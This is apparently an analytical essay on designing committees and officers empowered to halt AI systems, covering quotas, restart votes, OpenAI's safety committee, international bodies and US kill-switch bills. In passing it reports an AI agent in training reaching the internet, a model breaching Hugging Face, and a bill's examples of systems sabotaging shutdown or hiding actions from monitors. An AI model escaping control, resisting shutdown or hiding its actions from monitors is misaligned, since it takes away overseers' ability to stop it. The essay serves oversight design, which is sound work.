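The targets come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the last figure from OpenAI's *Control Room*. The times for 20 September, when an agent in training reached the public internet, are in Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

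If carrying out a stop takes 35 seconds, nearly all the remaining delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The 30-minute rule also depends on a person to apply it, because staff "are expected to pause the activity". In September the stop came two hours after the 30 minutes had run out. One incident is little evidence, but it shows that a deadline can slip when someone has to act on it.

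Half an hour is often too short to assemble a committee. Suppose each member has an independent 50% chance of being able to join a call at half an hour's notice. A committee of four would reach a quorum of three 31% of the time, and a committee of five would reach it 50% of the time. At least one of the five would be free 97% of the time. Email doesn't help, because a Delaware committee that acts without a meeting needs the written consent of *every* member by default. A phone call counts as a meeting and needs only a quorum, so the chair should call when time is short.

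Some emergencies allow more time. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI believes its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. A day is enough for a committee to meet by phone, but hardly enough to read a long file and commission new tests.

The committee itself can therefore decide whether to block a release, start or resume a large training run, or withdraw a product whose harms build up over weeks. If a running job may already be doing damage, a duty officer or an automatic rule has to make the decision to stop it, and the committee reviews that decision afterwards. An automatic rule suits research jobs, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. A duty officer is better when stopping could hurt people, for example because a hospital relies on the model. If a popular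 product starts causing serious harm, the officer could restrict it at once and the committee could meet within a day to decide whether to withdraw it.

The duty officer could be a member of the stop body rather than an employee who reports to the chief executive. A Delaware committee can delegate all its powers to a subcommittee of one, unless the corporation's documents forbid it. Members could take turns being on call for a week, each with full authority to halt a system during that time. Five busy people may not want to be on call every fifth week, so a company would probably still need trained staff for the first half hour.

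### One person to stop, several to restart

Letting one person stop a system is much less alarming if that person can't keep it stopped. A system should stay halted for as long as enough members to meet the quota want it halted. With *n* members and a quota of *k*, restarting it therefore takes this many approvals:

n − k + 1

With five members and a quota of two for halting, the matching threshold for a restart is four approvals. If any one member can order a temporary stop, the example committee will briefly stop 41% of safe systems, and 8% of safe systems will stay off after the restart vote. The final results are the same as with a quota of two, but the system is off while the members decide. If a restart needed all five approvals, any one member could make the stop permanent.

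American rules for nuclear weapons make it easier to refuse a launch than to carry one out. Two officers must turn their keys together to launch a land-based missile, and a crew in a second control centre must do the same. Either officer can stop their crew's attempt by refusing. But the president alone can order a launch, and the officers check whether the order is authentic without judging whether it is wise. A two-person rule for restarting an AI system would likewise stop one impatient engineer from switching it back on. It would do little about an error that both people share, so the committee should decide whether to restart.

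Many oil, chemical and construction companies give every worker the authority to stop a job that looks unsafe, but workers often don't use it. In 2011 Phillip Ragain and fellow safety consultants reported from a survey of more than 2,600 employees that people stepped in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had this authority in 2010, but the crew explained away a failed pressure test and carried on. The blowout that followed killed eleven people.

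Toyota has had more success. An assembly worker who notices a problem pulls a cord that summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the leader hasn't cleared the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same structure. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reported that the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that one of those pulls typically stopped the line.

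The cord probably gets so much use because most pulls cause almost no disruption and a leader comes to help. A worker who halts an oil rig holds up the whole crew, with no guarantee that anyone will agree. Car assembly is also repetitive and its faults are easy to see, so an AI duty officer will have a harder job than a Toyota worker. Still, a company can copy the conditions by making short stops routine, sending help within minutes, and protecting anyone who stops a system in good faith from punishment, even if the alarm was false. It can also run unannounced drills and record how long people take to act, since only a drill will show whether an on-call officer who has stopped nothing in a year had nothing to stop.

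Before voting on a restart, members should have a written account of what caused the stop and what has changed since. They can also approve the restart in stages, as OpenAI did after its 2026 training pause, when it resumed smaller jobs before larger ones.

### Expiry dates and renewal votes

Many-to-restart rules protect against a hasty restart, but they could leave a harmless system halted indefinitely. The simplest remedy is an expiry date, after which the system restarts unless the committee renews the halt. But the system would then also restart if too few members were present to vote. If a committee of four fails to reach a quorum 18% of the time, as in the example above, then 18% of the dangerous systems it had correctly halted would restart at the first deadline.

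Setting a deadline for answering a request to lift a halt is safer than letting the halt expire automatically. Under the FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999), the agency must reply in writing within 30 days once a company has fully addressed the problems behind a hold and asked for its removal. The trial stays on hold until the agency allows it to resume, even though a new trial can start if the agency doesn't respond. A stop body could adopt the same rule and add that if it misses the deadline, its alternates must decide within a week. Automatic expiry makes more sense for the withdrawal of a popular product, where most of the burden falls on outsiders, as long as two members are enough to renew the halt.

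Renewal votes can correct mistakes if members learn something new before voting again. Suppose the example committee has a quota of two and holds a second vote on independent evidence. The share of safe systems still halted falls from 8.1% to 0.7%, and the share of dangerous systems that get through rises from 0.7% to 1.3%. A renewal vote should follow a new test, because members who only reread the same file will probably vote the same way.

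Renewal can also become a habit. Under a 1976 law, an American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. A state of emergency there lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last at most three months, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the members.

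Rising thresholds fit emergencies better than AI halts. A government may want to keep its emergency powers because it enjoys them, but a dangerous model doesn't become safer by being off for six months. Harm the halt has already done shouldn't affect the vote either, since releasing the model won't undo it. The number of votes required should depend on the length of the extension, because that determines how much harm the further delay would do. If a needless delay of one month puts the cost ratio at 100, a delay of four months puts it at about 25, and the best quota for the example committee rises from two to three. Two members could then extend a halt for a month at a time, and three could extend it for longer.

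The person who ordered a halt should not hear the appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act would send a company's first appeal back to the secretary who issued the order. A federal appeals court could review the order if the company applied within 60 days, but the order would have no expiry date. The European procedure separates the roles better. If one country's authority withdraws a system and another country's authority objects, the European Commission's *Article 81* sends the dispute to the Commission. The Commission normally has six months to rule, which is a long time for a developer to wait. If it finds the withdrawal unjustified, the national authority must lift the measure.

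Companies ask for halts to wait until they have appealed. When the FDA revised its drug-trial rules in 1987, one commenter wanted most holds on trials to take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted every appeal. The agency replied that its procedures had to suit a process that gives reviewers little time to decide. That reasoning applies even more strongly to AI, because an agent can do its damage in an afternoon.

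One person's power to stop things can also be abused, as it was in Poland's old parliament. From the mid-seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session and void everything it had passed, and foreign powers paid deputies to do so. About a third of the roughly 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, mostly because of this veto. A duty officer with shares in a rival company could do something similar by ordering one 72-hour stop after another. The charter should require written reasons within a day and bar anyone from stopping a system again on evidence the committee has already considered. Only the committee should be able to take an officer off the rota for such a repeated stop, or management will use that power against officers who stop the right systems.

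## Two worked designs: a company committee and a council of states

Suppose a company that builds frontier models sets up a committee only to decide whether a finished model may go to customers. The company has to choose the committee's size, quota and procedures together, because each choice affects how well the others work.

The comparison needs six inputs, all illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real committee. One model in twenty is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Each member detects 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm about 10% of safe ones. Members' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the middle of the range that seems reasonable for a stop body. One in ten members who favour a halt gives way under pressure, independently of the others.

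The next table includes a staged rule for five members. If two or more vote to halt, the release is blocked. If only one does, the model goes to outside testers and is released only if they find nothing. The testers have the same error rates as a member but err independently, and an unnecessary round of tests does a tenth as much harm as a needless halt. Losses are per 100 models, with one needless halt counted as 1.

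| Design | Missed halts | Needless halts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 28% | 9% | 149 |
| Five members, one vote to halt | 1.6% | 29% | 35 |
| Five members, two votes | 6.8% | 11% | 45 |
| Five members, three votes | 19% | 3.9% | 97 |
| Nine members, five votes (a majority) | 16% | 2.9% | 82 |
| Nine members, two votes | 1.5% | 20% | 27 |
| Five members, staged rule | 2.6% | 13% | 27 |
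| Block every model without a vote | 0% | 100% | 95 |

A quota of two votes out of five was best when members were independent and never gave way. Here it does worse than one vote out of five, because shared errors and defections both make a second vote to halt a dangerous model less likely. Three votes out of five does slightly worse than blocking every model, and a single officer does much worse.

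The staged rule ties with a quota of two on a committee of nine, but it needs four fewer qualified people and blocks fewer safe models, so it is probably the better choice for most companies. But it depends on the outside testers. It beats a plain quota of one if they catch at least half of the dangerous models that a lone objector sends them, and a plain quota of two if they catch more than about one in eight.

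### Where the ranking changes

Each row of the next table changes one input. "Best design" means the best of the seven committees and officers above.

| Change | Best design | Its loss | Loss under the staged rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio of 10 | Five votes of nine | 11 | 15 |
| Cost ratio of 1,000 | Two votes of nine | 95 | 144 |
| 0.5% of models dangerous | Five votes of nine | 11 | 16 |
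| 20% of models dangerous | Two votes of nine | 47 | 64 |
| Members err independently | Staged rule | 15 | 15 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | Staged rule | 34 | 34 |
| 30% give way separately | Two votes of nine | 33 | 41 |
| 10% chance that all give way together, none separately | Staged rule | 72 | 72 |
| Members catch half of dangerous models | One vote of five | 91 | 98 |

With the other inputs unchanged, a majority vote of nine members works best when the cost ratio is below about 17, the staged rule works best from about 17 to about 100, and a quota of two out of nine works best above that. A company that can find only five qualified members should use a quota of three below a ratio of about 11, a quota of two from about 11 to about 16, the staged rule from about 16 to about 260, and a quota of one above that.

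At a ratio of 1,000, even the best committee does no better than blocking every model. Anyone who accepts that ratio and the other inputs should want much better evidence before allowing any release. The same is true if members catch only half of the dangerous models.

Under the staged rule, pressure that reaches all members at once causes about 45 more units of loss than separate defections at the same rate. This difference is larger than the gap between the staged rule and a plain quota of two. Once a company has ruled out the worst quotas, it may gain more from protecting committee members from such pressure than from refining the rule.

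### A model charter, and OpenAI's committee

The next table turns the staged rule into a short charter and sets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee against it.

| Item | Model charter | OpenAI's committee | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Five members and two alternates, none with a job, board seat or shares in the company | Probably five members; three were also company directors in 2025 | Partly meets |
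| Expertise | Two independent AI safety experts with separate sources of evidence; others who know hacking, biology and investigations | Two AI researchers, a former cyber commander, a lawyer and a technology executive | Partly meets; no biologist |
| Quota | Five approvals: release. Four: release if outside tests find nothing. Three or fewer: halt | Not in the public agreements | Cannot judge |
| First ballot | Sealed written estimates and votes before discussion; chair speaks last | Not public | Cannot judge |
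| Default | No release without a decision | The state agreement and OpenAI's own framework point different ways | Unclear |
| Quorum | Four, counting alternates who are standing in | Not in the public agreements | Cannot judge |
| Restart | Four approvals, after a new test and a written account of what changed | Not public | Cannot judge |
| Tenure | One five-year term, with one ending each year; removal only for listed causes | Committee terms not public; shareholders can dismiss company directors | Terms unknown; removal falls short |
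| Publication | Decisions, reasons and a yearly count of halts and delays; named votes under seal with a state attorney general | The chair would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release | Falls short |

The alternates make the high quorum workable. If each person misses one meeting in five, a committee of five has at least four members available only 74% of the time. With two alternates, at least four of the seven people are available 97% of the time. An empty seat counts as a missing approval, so nobody can speed up a release by leaving a seat vacant.

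The charter covers only releases. Withdrawing a popular product does more harm to outsiders than blocking a release, so it should need three votes. A duty officer should handle running jobs.

Public documents are not enough to judge four of the nine items, including the quota, which matters most. Accounts of the committee's power also differ in how strong they make it. In a 2024 statement, OpenAI gave the authority to delay a release to the committee "along with the full board", which leaves open whether the committee could act alone. In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) republished, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases", and a request is weaker than the order that California's memorandum allows. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee's remit as covering safety practices across all of OpenAI, which supports a broad reading of its powers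 but doesn't amount to authority to stop a training run.

Another concern is that, under the 2024 arrangements, company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, which makes its members more likely to make the same mistakes. OpenAI could answer most of these questions by publishing the committee's rules, without revealing anything about any particular model.

### Advice on AI ethics boards

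Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) is the closest published guide, and it describes larger bodies. Most of the boards in its survey had 10 to 20 members. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what users may post, had 22, and Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee had 20. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board should grow with its workload, though they warn that qualified people are hard to find and that discussion is harder in a large group.

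A release committee decides a handful of cases a year, so workload is a weak reason to enlarge it. Under the guide, a large ethics board can also assign release decisions to a permanent deployment committee. The board could then supply the range of views and the alternates, while the committee's five members read the whole file and vote.

The guide and the model charter agree on removal. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason to remove a member, and would never allow removal over a substantive decision. They also think a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members. That keeps management out of appointments, but people tend to choose colleagues who think as they do, which would make members more likely to share the same errors. An outside body should therefore fill at least the two seats for safety experts.

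Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or majority can bias a board towards inaction. Whether that is dangerous depends on what happens when the board does not act. Under the model charter, a release is blocked unless the committee acts, so the bias causes needless halts. If models launch unless the committee objects, the bias lets through models that should have been halted. Schuett and colleagues also note that a board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency, so the charter should let any member call a meeting.

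They warn that if a company agrees by contract to obey an outside board and then ignores it, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. Meta's board was the only one they found whose decisions bound the company, and it rules on posts, where obeying costs the company little. A contract with a frontier developer would need penalties large enough to outweigh the profit from a launch, or a regulator who could enforce the halt.

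### How states vote on each other's conduct

A council of states faces a harder version of the same problem, because no higher authority can enforce a contract among its members. Two existing bodies treat a powerful member's objection in opposite ways.

The United Nations Security Council has 15 members. Except on procedure, a decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision. In February 2022, eleven members voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, three abstained, and Russia defeated it with the only vote against. The UN Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on binding enforcement, where a recusal rule would matter most.

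For AI, this amounts to requiring five states to agree unanimously before a system is halted. Suppose each permanent member recognises a dangerous system 80% of the time and otherwise vetoes the halt. If they judge independently, vetoes would block 67% of needed halts. Real vetoes would be less random, but worse in one respect, because the United States and China lead the world in AI and each could veto any halt of its own developers' systems.

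The case for the veto is that a vote cannot make a nuclear power obey. An order that such a state openly defies could weaken the council or start a war, and the great powers would probably never have joined a body that could give them orders. Since 2022 a veto has at least triggered a General Assembly debate within ten working days. The debate can't reverse the veto, but it puts pressure on the state to explain itself, much as having to answer objections in writing would put pressure on a committee.

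The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a board of 35 states, none of which has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, and the budget and a few other matters need two-thirds. Abstentions don't count as votes. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against.

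A board like this could declare an AI system dangerous over the objection of the state that hosts it. But the nuclear board cannot close a plant. It can report a breach to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action. Under majority voting, then, a powerful state cannot block the finding alone, but it may still be able to block the halt. The finding is still useful because other governments can respond by refusing to sell chips or to let the system into their markets.

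### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with present methods, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either state could veto its decisions. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps these rules.

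Requiring consensus affects starting a training run differently from pausing one. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing before training starts, so starting a run requires unanimity and either state can prevent it. Once a run is under way, the technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour. Read literally, the general veto covers that order too, so the state whose company is training the model could cancel the pause. Halting a run would then require unanimity at the stage when evidence of danger is most likely to appear.

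Tightening the limits is also hard. The technical body's director-general can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, so a state that dislikes the new limit only has to wait. If the council later grew to five members and each had an independent 80% chance of supporting a needed change, the chance that all of them would agree would fall from 64% to 33%.

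The strongest argument for consensus is that the ban is already in the treaty, so it stays in force if the council deadlocks. No majority can loosen the limits over one state's objection. According to the draft's notes, powerful countries will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept being outvoted. Consensus also gives the director-general some independence, because removal would seem to need both states' consent. But reappointment after four years would seem to need it too, so either state could punish a director-general who wanted a second term.

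However, a fixed limit becomes less protective as researchers learn to train stronger models with fewer calculations. The draft restricts that research and provides for monitoring medium-sized runs for signs of progress, but one state could still block a response to the findings.

The treaty's last resort doesn't need a council vote. A state with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could impose sanctions or, in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, attack the facility. The council would review only afterward whether the attack was necessary, so one state's mistake could start a war. A needless attack does much more harm than a needless pause, so an attack should require more agreement than a pause, but the draft requires less.

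A different rule for pauses could fix part of this. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization has adopted rulings in trade disputes unless its members agree by consensus to reject them, so the losing state cannot block a ruling alone. Under the same rule, a pause would stand until both the United States and China voted to lift it. A determined member could still obstruct the system, as the United States did by blocking new appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear new cases.

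If that rule would keep a state from signing the treaty, a less demanding option would be a pause that neither state could veto for 30 days. It would give inspectors time to examine the model, and a state that wanted to resume training afterwards would have to say so openly.

### American shutdown bills

The bills before the US Congress in 2026 mostly avoid committees. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could block an order. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes all three officials as having authority to step in, but the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the decision to the Homeland Security secretary, acting through an agency director.

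The secretary could act only after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill would therefore add little protection before a release, when a company committee is most active. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, which might not deter a developer with billions in revenue.

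The best arguments for a single decision-maker are speed and clear responsibility. One official can act within an hour, must report each order to Congress, and cannot blame a committee for the decision. The best argument against is that the president can dismiss the official at any time. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* noted that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The administration could shut down a company it disliked or spare one it favoured. With the illustrative inputs above, a lone officer misses 28% of dangerous systems even without political loyalties. A small panel with fixed terms could review each order within days, and could issue an order itself if the secretary refused to act.

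The bill was still in committee in late November and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. But Lieu will then be part of the House majority's leadership and could reintroduce it.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism but let the companies decide when to use it. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate in September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and a single objection, from Senator Rand Paul, was enough to stop the fast track. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy's approach has the advantage that the engineers who know a system would control its switch and no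 politician could abuse it, but it would not force an unwilling company to shut a system down.

Giella reports that Bill Gates objected to the whole debate. Gates said that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and he wanted lawmakers to require monitoring instead. His point about monitoring has some force, because a switch is useful only if somebody notices the danger and has the authority and nerve to use it.

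| Body or proposal | What a halt requires | What a powerful opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine votes of 15 and no veto | Any permanent member can block it |
| Nuclear agency's board | A majority of those voting, for a finding only | Lose the vote and refuse to comply |
| MIRI draft, before a large run | Refusal by either state's inspectors | Nothing within the rules |
| MIRI draft, during a run | An order from the technical body | Apparently veto the order |
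| MIRI draft, lower limits after 30 days | Consent of both states | Withhold consent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An order from one official, after an incident | A president can dismiss the official |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company's own decision | Management can decline to act |

### Signs that a stop body is failing

A body can have a good charter and still do nothing. Outsiders seldom see its meetings, so they must rely on indirect signs, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

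| Sign | What may be wrong | What else it could mean | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded dissent | Members defer to each other or fear reprisals | Discussion resolved the disagreements, or the minutes leave them out | The sealed first ballots |
| No halt or delay, ever | The body approves whatever it receives | Staff fix or drop weak models before it sees them | Models that staff changed or cancelled, and why |
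| A decision announced before the body meets | The vote is a formality | The launch date was provisional, or members had already met by phone | Dated votes and drafts of the announcement |
| Departures after a dissent | Management is punishing critics | A term ended, a better job came up, or the member left in protest | A private interview with the person who left |

An auditor can learn more from a long run of releases without a delay than from a short one. With the illustrative inputs, a committee using the staged rule would delay about a third of the models it reviewed, either for tests or for longer. Three releases in a row without a delay would happen 31% of the time, so they would prove little. An auditor who saw ten in a row, which would happen only 2% of the time, should suspect that members were approving by habit or raising far fewer false alarms than the inputs assume.

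OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows why the second innocent explanation needs checking. If staff stopped the model before the committee voted, the committee's record would show no halt even though the company's safety process had worked. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said outsiders needed a way to determine how the company had reached its decision. Separate yearly counts of halts by the committee and by staff would partly meet that need.

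Two of the signs appeared together at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board. Schuett and colleagues report that nine of the board's eleven members resigned publicly. The resignations were evidence both that the company had bypassed its board and that the members took their job seriously.

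Resigning makes more sense on a board like Axon's, which could only advise, than on a stop body, because publicity is an advisory board's main source of power. A member who resigns from a stop body gives up a vote to halt and may let management influence who fills the seat. A member who can still vote should usually stay, record their dissent and make the company try to remove them.
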